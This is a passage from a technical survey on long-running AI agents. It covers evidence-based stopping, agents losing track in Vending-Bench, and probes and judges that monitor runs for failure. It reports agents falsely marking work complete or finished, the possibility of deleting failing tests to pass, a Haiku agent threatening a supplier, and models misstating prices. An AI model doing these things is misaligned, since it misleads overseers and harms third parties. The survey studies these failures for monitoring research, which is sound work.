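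Suppose the task is to find the region with the highest sales in March. The certificate might give "North" as the answer, cite two database lookups, and describe the calculation as adding up sales by region and picking the region with the largest total. An ordinary program then checks that the lookups exist, succeeded and cover March, repeats the calculation, and compares the results. If any check fails, the program sends the agent the reason, and the run continues.

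Liu tested this on synthetic data tasks. Half the runs started with complete evidence and the other half with some of it missing. The comparison included an existing rule-based controller and a language model that read the whole record and decided whether the agent could stop.

| | Stopped without support (of 66 unfinished starts) | Supported completions (of 132 runs) | Continued needlessly (of 66 finished starts) |
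|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based controller | 40 | 92 | 0 |
| Language model as judge | 18 | 64 | 21 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 97 | 0 |

The language model made both errors and the certificate check made neither, but the number of completed tasks barely rose. The rule-based controller and the certificate check both handled all 66 finished starts correctly, so their results on the unfinished starts can be found by subtraction. The controller completed 26 with support and stopped prematurely on 40, while the certificate check completed 31 and left 35 without a supported answer. The check mostly turned false claims of success into visibly incomplete runs. Each run allowed only four decisions and three more tool calls, so longer runs might recover more often.

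The check added an average of 0.90 turns, 4,653 tokens and 2.3 seconds per run compared with the controller, at a cost of about a quarter of a cent. Writing the contract may take more work. For the coding agent, the contract could require that the new test fails on the old code and that the full suite passes on the final version. It would also need to protect the existing tests, or the agent could delete the failing ones and still qualify. A contract for making a program as fast as possible is harder to write, because no list of results can show that the program couldn't be faster. Liu also stresses that a certificate shows only that the record supports the answer, so if the database is wrong, the certified answer will be wrong too.

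*CHILL-Harness* (2026) combines a learned signal with explicit evidence and lets the agent stop only if both indicate completion. Passing tests or a successful build count as strong evidence. A valid final answer counts as weak evidence, which is enough if the record contains no errors or failed commands. An agent that never ran a test has no failed test on record, so only the learned signal can keep it from stopping too early.

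## Losing track in long runs

An agent may lose track of a task while it keeps working. It may drop the goal, forget what it has done, misjudge the current state, or repeat an action that isn't working. These failures look alike from outside because the agent stays busy without making progress, but they need different remedies.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) reports agent runs with all four. In runs of up to 2,000 messages, each agent managed a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It had to find suppliers, order goods by email, have a helper agent stock the machine, and set prices. None of these steps is hard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but in its worst run it sold nothing.

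### Four failures in published runs

One Sonnet agent lost track of its goal. Sales were poor because it hadn't worked out how to stock its vending machine, but it blamed the location. It looked up permits for a new site, tried to get a tax number, and arranged meetings with suppliers about other kinds of business.

Even in the most profitable Sonnet run, the agent seemed to forget what it had done. When the machine ran low, the agent ordered more goods instead of using the stock it had in storage.

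Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before a delivery arrived, and wrongly concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It then emailed the supplier every day, making increasingly serious threats and eventually giving "1-second" notice of legal action. The goods were in storage for most of that time.

The worst o3-mini run ended in a loop. The agent began describing its tool calls in words instead of making them. It wrote that it was moving on to the next day, but nothing happened. The harness then prompted it to continue, and it repeated the message. This went on for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended.

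Many of these breakdowns began with the same small mistake about time. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent told its helper to stock the machine that morning. The goods came later in the day, so the helper reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In the shortest Sonnet run, the agent instead declared the business closed, reported the $2 fee to the FBI as theft, and answered further prompts by insisting that the business was dead. The failure began with a wrong belief about a delivery, though a probe for goal drift might flag such a run. Repeated prompts from the harness to continue the mission didn't help, but an accurate stock count might have.

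### From 99% to 37%

Even rare mistakes add up over a long run. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, then

chance of no mistakes in t steps = pᵗ

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, its chance of completing t steps without an error is p^t. Over 100 steps, that chance is about 37% at 99% reliability per step and 90% at 99.9%. It falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that small gains in reliability can make much longer tasks possible.

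The formula underestimates the chance of success for agents that notice and fix their mistakes, and overestimates it if reliability falls during the run. If accuracy declined steadily from 99% on the first step to 95% on the hundredth, the chance of a run without errors would be about 5%.

Sinha and colleagues measured the decline with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%.

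The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over many turns. Their accuracy slowly declined when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The main difficulty is therefore keeping track of the current state while doing something else.

### Errors that breed errors

Accuracy might fall because the text gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers to make a chosen share of them wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the total changed by the right amount, so an old error didn't count twice.

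Even when every earlier answer in the history was correct, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone lowers their accuracy somewhat. The largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, stayed nearly perfect. But each increase in the share of wrong answers in the history lowered accuracy further, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, in which models learn to continue a text plausibly, and another error is a plausible continuation of a text full of errors.

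Self-conditioning raises an agent's error rate only after its first mistake, so it doesn't change the chance of a flawless run. Suppose the error rate is 1% per step until the first mistake and 10% afterward. Over 100 steps, the chance of a flawless run is 37%, the same as if the rate had stayed at 1%, but the average number of mistakes rises from 1 to about 4.3. An agent that could have recovered from one mistake may not recover from several.

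Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Telling models to re-check the total each turn worked less well, since the checks introduced new errors and used up the context window. Showing a Gemma model only its most recent turns helped. That remedy suits this task unusually well, because the model needs only the latest total from its history.

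Sinha and colleagues also looked for the pattern in failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a shopping task, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household chores. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages are weak evidence that early errors caused later ones, because a task that is too hard for the agent would produce both.

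### Does a full context window cause the breakdown?

In Vending-Bench, the agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. Backlund and Petersson compared the day the history reached this limit with the day the agent stopped selling anything.

| Average, in simulated days | Context full | Sales stopped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 | +34 |
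| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 | +14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 | +6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 | +2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 | −24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 | −86 |

The paper reports a correlation of only 0.167 between the two dates and concludes that memory limits don't explain the breakdowns. But the correlation is 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose average and worst results are identical and so may come from a single run. The higher figure doesn't show that the context window causes the breakdowns either, because both dates are in simulated days, and a model that writes little per day will reach both later.

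Seven of the nine models stopped selling after the context was full. The text had stopped growing by then, so growing length can't be the whole cause. Forgetting could contribute, since old messages start to disappear once the context is full, but two other findings are evidence against it as the main cause. GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of history than with 10,000, and the misread delivery emails were usually only a few days old. A full context may make failures worse, but these agents could also fail without one.

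### Current models

Newer models do much better over long runs. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the test to a simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. An unofficial summary, *Vending-Bench* (2026), states that the harness trims the context to about 69,000 tokens, so the agent cannot see most of the year at once. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no decline. In the original test, every model's tool use fell markedly after about 120 days. Part of the improvement may come from the new version's better tools for notes and reminders.

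Models still have smaller lapses of memory. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) says that models "misremember prices all the time". It therefore counts a false price in an email as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

An agent can score low without losing track. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth on a vending benchmark. The model treated ordinary events, such as a supplier going bankrupt, as possible parts of a test. It also placed small orders and bargained weakly. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending benchmark, says more generally that final results reveal little about why an agent failed.

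The same caution applies to *MerchantBench*, which has agents run an online store for 365 simulated days. Agents have to follow individual orders whose outcomes arrive late, so the task depends heavily on keeping track. The best of the eight models, in its better setup, ended with 27.3% of the net assets that human participants achieved. Some of that gap may reflect poor business decisions rather than lost track of orders.

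### A coarse map inside the model

When an agent makes a mistake, its behaviour alone can't show whether it misunderstood its situation or understood it and chose badly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by probing GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through mazes 7 to 15 squares wide. At each step the prompt showed the whole maze as text, and the model chose to go up, down, left or right.

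The researchers trained probes on the residual stream to predict what was on each square. On mazes 11 squares wide, a linear probe was right for 39% of squares and a small neural network for 76%, so the model doesn't store the map in a simple linear form. The decoded map was blurred and showed walls poorly, but the most likely positions it gave for the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off.

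This blur might explain some of the agent's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% would have been right on the decoded map. But a randomly distorted map would also make some wrong moves look right, and there was no comparison with one. Overall, the agent's moves fitted the real maze better than the decoded map (87% against 82.5%), so the probe probably recovers only a rough copy of what the model acts on.

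The probes' map accuracy fell from 75% just before the model reasoned to 60% just after. A second decoder was tested on predicting the agent's next ten moves from the same states.

| Decoded correctly | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares of the map | 75% | 60% | – |
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |

The decoder predicted sequences of up to four moves better from the states after reasoning, but longer sequences better from the states before it. Even from those earlier states, it got all of the next five moves right only 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the wider surroundings to the next action. The model's final state may also carry less of the longer plan because the written reasoning already contains it.

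The decoder could also estimate roughly how many moves the run would take, which in a maze is close to a measure of progress. But the prompt shows the distance to the goal, so this forecast is easier than the ones an agent usually has to make.

The evidence that the model uses the decoded map is weak. When the researchers copied in internal states from a maze where the agent or goal was in a different place, the model's moves changed only if they replaced the states at every layer at once, either at the maze tokens or at the token just before the answer. Replacing the states at a single layer, at the tokens the probes read, had no effect.

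Arghal and colleagues report that even leading models backtrack needlessly when they can see only part of a maze. Their own agent had nothing to remember, because the prompt always showed the whole maze, but it still sometimes went back and forth between squares. To limit this, they cut runs off at one and a half times the shortest route. The agent was also prone to distraction, picking up a useless key in 17% of runs in a maze with no door to open.

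### Signs that the agent needs its memory

When older text has left the context, an agent has to recognise that it needs something it can no longer see. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, looked for signs of this in the residual stream just before an action, using 72,912 such moments from 2,521 runs. A language model labelled the moments when the history needed compressing and those when the agent needed to recall evidence no longer in its context.

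| AUC | Need to compress | Need to recall |
|---|---|---|
| Context length and turn number | 0.751 | 0.552 |
| Linear probe on the residual stream | 0.831 | 0.765 |

Length and turn number predict the need to compress fairly well, but they hardly predict the need to recall. The probe predicts the need to recall better than they do, which is good evidence of a signal that isn't just position. The compression signal was weak in the early layers and strongest at the end of the network, while the recall signal peaked in the middle.

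Most of the signal seems to come from recent text. When Wang and colleagues cut the context to the instructions and the last two turns, about a quarter of the tokens, the probe still reached 0.776 for compression and 0.761 for recall. So the model can probably produce these signals without a running record of the whole job. It may be enough that the latest turn refers to a missing file or result.

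The probe learned to match the labelling model's judgement, which may differ from what would have helped the agent. Wang and colleagues describe their results as predictive and do not claim that the agent uses the signal. In their memory system, a single Qwen3.5-9B model reads the recent text and decides when to compress, even for agents based on other models, so the signal comes from a model observing the run rather than from the agent.

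### What a summary does to the counts

Compaction discards the text of old turns along with the model's internal states for them, and the model computes new states from a summary. Suppose that after turn 30, a 4,000-token summary replaces the hypothetical coding agent's whole history.

| | True value | What the model can work from |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the run | 100,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens of text |
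| Step index | 30 turns | No earlier turns to count |
| Clock time | 127 minutes | Any times the summary mentions |
| Token budget | 100,000 of 200,000 spent | Any figure the harness supplies |
| Subtasks finished | 3 of 4 | Any list in the summary |

A summary such as "Fixed the bug and wrote the new test; the full suite still fails" preserves the state of the work but not the running totals of time and budget. The model can still infer that most subtasks are complete, but it can't tell that it has spent two hours and half its budget.

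Summaries can also preserve mistakes. If a vending agent wrongly records in its summary that an order has arrived, it loses its best chance of noticing the error when the summary replaces the email that gave only an expected date. Leaving failed attempts out of a summary removes the kind of history that led to more errors in the running-total task, but the agent may then try the same failed fix again.

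In *Context engineering*, Isabella He (2026) compares compaction with two other ways to save space: deleting old tool results and keeping notes in memory files. If a harness deletes only the tool results, the agent can still count its earlier calls, though its position in the text moves earlier. Memory files can survive both compaction and the deletion of tool results.

### Progress files and task lists

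For this reason, developers keep records outside the model. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a post from November 2025, covers jobs too long for one context window. Ash Prabaker and Andrew Wilson of Anthropic describe the method in a talk published by AI Engineer. A first agent turns the user's request into a list of features, each with a flag for whether it passes its tests. It also sets up a progress file, a start-up script and a Git repository, which stores every version of the code. Later agents can start from these files even when earlier work is no longer in the context. The developers stored the feature list as JSON because models were less likely to overwrite it in that format.

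An online summary with the same title, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, lists the failures that led to this design. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code and no notes. Later agents saw that much of the work was already done and declared the project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them properly.

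The feature list keeps agents from losing track of the goal, and the progress file and Git history show them what earlier agents did. Only the tests provide fresh evidence about the current state, since the progress file can contain the last agent's mistakes.

A record is also useless if the agent doesn't read it. Vending-Bench gave agents three kinds of storage with no set size limit. Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day, with sales, stock levels and a comment on how the day had gone, but never retrieved one. GPT-4o mini used its memory tools about equally often whether it could see 10,000 or 60,000 tokens of history. Having the harness put the record into the context at the start of each session is therefore safer than relying on the agent to look it up.

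Direct evidence that written records improve results is limited. Anthropic had a single agent build a program for making video games and gave the same task to a harness in which a planner, a builder and an evaluator exchanged files. Before each piece of work, the builder and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as done, with 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The harness cost more than 20 times as much and produced a playable game, whereas the characters in the single agent's game didn't respond to the controls. But this was one task, and the harness added planning and independent testing as well as records.

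Shan and colleagues' counting experiment isolates the role of a record better, though on a much smaller scale. Blanking out the model's written list ruined its answers. A similar test for agents would falsely mark one unfinished feature as passing in the agent's list. An agent that relies on the list should skip that feature, while one that checks the current state of the work should find the fault.

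How much of this structure an agent needs depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped dividing the work into separately graded pieces because the model could stay coherent without the division. Anthropic kept the planner because, without it, the builder started before specifying the work and produced a program with fewer features. The evaluator remained worth using only for tasks near the limit of what the model could do alone.

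## Reading progress signals to monitor agents

The harness counts tokens and turns, has a clock and enforces the budget, so a supervisor can get from it much of what the earlier sections looked for inside the model. A monitor that reads activations is useful only for what the harness can't measure: how much of the work is done, whether it is on course, and whether the run will fail.

The best evidence on tracking the share of work done still comes from reasoning chains. Probes that classified each token by which tenth of the chain it was in beat a token-count baseline by only a few percentage points. Research on agents has focused on the quality of the work so far and the final outcome.

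### Whether the code works

A coding agent's progress should show in the program it is editing. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) tested whether that program's state can be read from the model's residual stream. Two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, worked on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 731 from SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark that also covers languages other than Python. With up to ten attempts per task, this produced 22,714 runs with a median of 52 steps.

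After every edit, the researchers tested the new version of the program and used the result to label all the tokens the model wrote until its next edit. They fitted linear probes at five layers to predict these labels. The best probes predicted whether the program passed all the benchmark's tests with an AUC of 0.83 for Qwen and 0.73 for Laguna, and they scored similarly when predicting whether fewer tests failed than at the start. Probes with shuffled labels scored 0.50. When probes fitted on one benchmark were tested on the other, their AUC fell by only 0.04 to 0.09.

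The researchers also fitted probes to predict whether the program would pass its tests a given number of steps later. For Laguna, the AUC fell from about 0.77 for the current program to 0.55 for the program 25 steps ahead on SWE-bench Verified, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on SWE-bench Pro. After that it levelled off slightly above chance. Silva and colleagues call this predictive range the latent programming horizon and conclude that agents anticipate edits they have yet to write.

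The results don't fully support that conclusion, because the median run contained only two edits, so the program 25 steps ahead is often the one the agent already has. A probe that detects only the current state would then predict the later state too, and its accuracy would fall as more runs included an edit in between. Evaluating the probe only on cases where an intervening edit changes the test result would show whether it detects foresight or just a current state that persists.

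Even the score for the current program may have a simpler explanation. The unedited program always fails the tests, because the task is to fix it. Suppose half the tokens come before the first edit, and the program passes 60% of the time after it. A detector that only registers whether the agent has made an edit would then have an AUC of 0.86, and the harness already has that information. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule out this explanation, but comparing the score with that of a baseline that uses the step number and the number of edits would.

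### On course or drifting

A run can fail after many sensible steps, so its outcome is a poor label for any single step. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an older open model, on expert runs in the household simulation ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. They then had the agent finish the task several times from each step and used the average final score as that step's reward. If three of four attempts succeeded, for example, the reward would be 0.75.

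To turn rewards into labels, they used conformal prediction, a method that compares a new case with known ones and limits how often the comparison goes wrong. Each step gets two p-values, one against known successful steps and one against known failing steps:

p = (1 + number of known steps at least as unusual) / (1 + number of known steps)

Suppose there are 99 known successful steps, and only four had a reward as low as the new step's. Then p is 5/100, or 0.05. This is below the threshold of 0.1, so the new step doesn't fit the successful group. If it fits the failing group, the method labels it a "failure". A step that fits both groups or neither gets no label. As long as new steps resemble the known ones, the method keeps the chance of labelling a successful step as a failure below 10%, and does the same for the opposite error.

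The guarantee covers only the labels, not the probes. At steps 2 to 10, linear probes matched the labels 83% to 100% of the time on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, 50% to 100% on new ones, and 60% to 95% in ALFWorld. These figures probably come from very few cases. The ScienceWorld scores include 83%, 91% and 92%, which fit 10 of 12, 10 of 11 and 11 of 12 labelled steps, and every ALFWorld score is a multiple of 5%. Leaving out ambiguous steps also makes the task easier than real monitoring. But each probe covers a single step number, so it can't score well by counting steps.

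Adding the success direction once, at step 3, raised the agent's accuracy in ScienceWorld by only 1.1%, compared with 2.8% for sampling several attempts and keeping the best.

*Goal-Drift Probes*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, reports much higher scores. Linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct predicted failure in ALFWorld three steps ahead with an AUC of 0.989, far above baselines that used the agent's behaviour, random projections or shuffled labels. Failing runs may simply be longer, so the researchers also removed the step index from the activations. This amounts to fitting a straight line to each number in the residual stream and keeping what is left over:

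h′ = h − (a + b × step index)

The AUC stayed at 0.939 or above at every layer. But the correction removes only the linear part, and the line-breaking research showed that a model can store a count along a curve, so some information about the step may remain.

On two fresh collections of runs, the probe's AUC was 0.88 to 0.91, which is a better guide to how it would perform in use. Even that may be optimistic, because a working monitor has to score every step without knowing how close the end is, and we can identify the point three steps before a failure only after the run has ended.

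### Aborting doomed runs

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, built a monitor that decides during a run whether to stop it. They ran three small models 800 times each on the shopping task WebShop and on TextCraft, a game about making items from recipes. After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe estimated the chance of failure from the residual stream at the last token of the agent's action. The monitor ended the run if the estimate exceeded a threshold.

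A series of checks, which the researchers call a cascade, can stop more good runs (those that would have succeeded) than a single check. Suppose two checks each pass 98% of good runs. Together they pass 98% if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. The researchers therefore set a target for the whole cascade, such as keeping 90% of good runs, and searched 46,656 combinations of settings for the one that saved the most tokens while meeting that target.

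| Generated tokens saved | Cascade, keeping 90% of good runs | Cascade, keeping 95% | Best single check, keeping 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 17.2% | 22.0% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 26.8% | 29.9% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 20.6% | 19.2% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 13.6% | 2.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 41.5% | 8.3% |

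On average, the probe kept close to the target share of good runs. The best time to check depended on the model and the task. For Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, the AUC was already 0.86 after one round, while for Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop it rose from 0.59 after one round to 0.90 after three. A monitor that used only simple statistics of the agent's behaviour, such as text length and error messages, saved fewer tokens. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop at the 95% target, it saved 9.9%, compared with 41.6% for the probe.

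On ALFWorld, the early AUC for Qwen-2.5-7B was 0.815, and the cascade saved 10.7% of tokens at the 95% target. *Goal-Drift Probes* used the same benchmark and a model of the same family and size, so probing close to the end may explain part of the gap between 0.815 and 0.989.

Claiming with 95% confidence that a monitor keeps at least 99% of good runs requires at least 299 successful test runs, even if the monitor stops none of them. If it kept only 99% of good runs, the chance of it stopping none of the 299 would be 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 0.05.

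### A hard task or a bad run

A probe can predict failure without learning anything about the run in progress. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* illustrates this with two tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs:

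| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | Right |
| Same task | Same task | 18 | Tie, counts half |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | Wrong |

The AUC over all pairs, known as the pooled AUC, is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90. Within each task it is 0.50, because every attempt gets the same score. In general,

pooled AUC = w × within-task AUC + (1 − w) × between-task AUC

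where w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task. In this example w is 0.18. In the benchmarks the researchers studied, which have many more tasks, it was at most 0.07%. With the between-task score held fixed, going from no ability to perfect ability to tell good and bad attempts at a task apart would raise the pooled AUC by less than 0.0004.

The effect is just as strong in real data from about 80,000 runs of a coding agent based on three Llama 3 models. The within-task scores compare only attempts by the same model at the same task, while the pooled scores also compare runs by different models.

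| Predictor | Pooled AUC | Within-task AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The model's failure rate on the task, ignoring the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Text and behaviour after 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| After 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| After 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| After 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Information about the run does appear, but late. The increase up to turn 10 also occurs among runs that lasted at least ten turns, so short runs dropping out doesn't fully explain it.

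The researchers then probed the models' activations, using the SWE-bench Verified runs that Silva and colleagues had collected. After one to ten turns, linear probes for eventual failure had an average within-task AUC of 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna, where 0.5 is chance. For Laguna, a baseline using only token position, its logarithm and the turn count beat the best probe's pooled AUC by 0.03 to 0.09 at every point tested, but the baseline's within-task AUC was about 0.50. The activations encoded length with an R² of up to 0.98, so a probe could easily use length as a clue to the task.

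This doesn't refute the finding about program states. Silva and colleagues asked whether the code works at a given point in the run, while the later analysis asked whether the run would eventually fail, using only its first ten turns. But Silva and colleagues' AUC of 0.83 is also a pooled score. Like Ruan and colleagues, they used separate tasks for fitting and testing, which stops a probe from memorising particular tasks but not from recognising that a new task is hard.

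The other two probe studies have the same problem. *Goal-Drift Probes* removes the step index but not the identity of the task, which its probes could read with 83.4% balanced accuracy. Kaur and colleagues used labels that can change during a run, which helps, but steps in hard tasks will still get the label "failure" more often.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) rebuilt a published probe that predicts from the first four tokens of reasoning whether the answer will be correct. On 128 maths problems, the pooled AUC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. The data contained 256 attempts at each problem, so the study could also compare attempts at the same problem, which removes differences between problems. The AUC then fell to 0.496, about chance. A new probe, fitted after subtracting each problem's average state, reached 0.556 at token 32. This remaining signal was concentrated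 in three of the 22 problems with enough failures to test. In two of those three, failed attempts were much shorter, as if the model had answered without reasoning.

Knowing which tasks are hard still helps in deciding where to spend tokens. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* replayed recorded runs under a fixed budget of two million tokens. Choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success per token solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 for taking them in turn. Adding a monitor that aborted runs after five turns didn't help. In simulations, aborting helped only when the monitor's within-task AUC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, and the early monitors tested in the paper reached 0.50 to 0.55. The replays had access to another model's past results, so a supervisor with entirely new tasks would gain less from choosing among them.

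The token savings that Ruan and colleagues measured can be real even if their probes mostly detect hard tasks, because abandoning a task the agent almost never solves saves tokens. But a supervisor might get much of that saving by not starting such tasks.

### Reading the transcript or asking the agent

A monitor can also read the agent's text. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to predict when Qwen3.6-27B would fail on SWE-bench Verified tasks. The monitor read the task description and the agent's last eight steps. In part of its training, it ranked a successful and a failed run of the same task at a similar stage, so it could not use task difficulty to tell them apart. It also raised no alarms in the first 20 steps, when there is the least evidence to judge from.

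With a threshold that stops about 5% of good runs, the monitor caught 30.5% of failing runs and saved 20.4% of tokens. A rule based on the number of steps alone caught 19.8% and saved 11.4%. The scores are still pooled, however, and much of the monitor's performance didn't depend on seeing the recent steps. A version without them caught 22.8% of failing runs when stopping about 5% of good runs. With a threshold that stops 25% of good runs, it caught 56.3%, compared with 68.3% for the full monitor. So the recent steps helped, but the monitor could predict most of these failures from the task description, perhaps together with the step count.

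*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared small trained monitors with much larger models acting as judges. All read the same shortened version of the agent's last three steps. In some tests, the judge was the same model as the agent, which is the closest any of these studies comes to asking the agent how it is doing. The AUC in the table comes from comparing moments at which runs had cost similar amounts.

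| SWE-bench Verified | AUC | Good runs kept | Failing runs caught | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent: GPT-5.6 Luna* | | | | |
| Small trained monitor | 0.622 | 99.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.633 | 91.8% | 20.2% | +116.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna itself | 0.600 | 90.8% | 14.3% | +8.4% |
| *Agent: Claude Sonnet 4.6* | | | | |
| Small trained monitor | 0.561 | 100.0% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
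| Claude Opus 5 | 0.747 | 95.7% | 32.3% | +34.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself | 0.602 | 97.5% | 3.0% | +10.3% |

Models showed no special insight into their own runs, but they had little chance to show any without their full context. Other results also give little reason to rely on an agent's assessment of its own work. In *Claim Laundering*, probes were considerably better than the models' own scores at detecting whether a step had worked, and the AutoLab agents that stopped early usually said the work was complete.

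It is still unclear whether activations reveal more than a transcript does. The behavioural monitor that performed worse than the probes on WebShop and TextCraft used five simple statistics, and a language model reading the full transcript might have done better. On the SWE-bench runs that researchers probed within tasks, neither activations nor observable behaviour predicted failure much better than chance in the first ten turns.

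### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 runs, of which 10% will fail. It catches 80% of the failing runs and raises a false alarm on 10% of the good ones. That gives 80 true alarms and 90 false ones, so more than half the alarms are wrong. If half the runs failed, the same monitor would give 400 true alarms and 50 false ones, and 89% of the alarms would be right.

A monitor looks more dependable on benchmarks where agents often fail than it would with a reliable agent, because more of its alarms are correct. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, about a third of Qwen3.6-27B's runs failed, and 76% of alarms were correct at the 5% setting. If only 10% of runs had failed, the same detection rates would make about 40% of alarms correct.

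These rates apply to whole runs, and a monitor that checks every step has many chances to make a mistake. If each step of a good run has a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in 20 steps is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

If a monitor checks an agent's progress score at every step and has a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm over 200 steps is 87%, assuming the steps are independent. Keeping that chance at 5% would require a per-step rate of about 0.026%. Scores at neighbouring steps tend to be similar, so the true chance over a run should be lower, but the threshold still has to be set using whole runs.

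Even then, the threshold may not suit new tasks. Liang and colleagues chose one that would stop at most 5% of successful runs in their calibration data. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, this threshold stopped 1.0% of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified and 27.8% on SWE-bench Pro. Successful runs were longer on Pro, but the median rose only from 13 steps to 16, which adds one check. Most of the increase probably came from higher failure scores for successful runs on unfamiliar projects.

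Intervening when a monitor predicts failure can lower an agent's success rate, even if the monitor is accurate. In *The Intervention Paradox* by Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), a language model critic intervened when it expected an agent to fail. The critic predicted failure with an AUC of 0.94, yet its interventions lowered one model's success rate by 26 percentage points and hardly affected another's. On ALFWorld, where the agents failed often, the interventions raised the success rate by 2.8 points. The researchers recommend a trial on 50 tasks to estimate how many failing runs an intervention rescues and how many it disrupts that would have succeeded.

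Wang and colleagues measured both effects for restarts, using the threshold that stops 25% of good runs. Restarting from scratch rescued 20.2% of the failing runs the monitor caught and lost 27.5% of the good runs it stopped by mistake. Letting the new run inspect and reuse the old run's code edits rescued 28.9% and lost 8.8%. Reusing the edits raised the share of tasks solved from 66.6% to 71.8% but used 44% more tokens, while restarting from scratch raised the share only to 66.8%.

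At the same rates, restarting from scratch after each of the example's 80 true and 90 false alarms would rescue 16 runs and lose 25. Keeping the old edits available would rescue 23 and lose 8, so the choice of response can determine whether the same alarms help or harm overall.

If the monitor simply stops runs, the question is whether it saves more than it costs. Let g be the share of execution cost it avoids, m its own cost as a share of execution cost, and r the share of good runs it stops. Liang and colleagues show that it multiplies the cost per solved task by

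(1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

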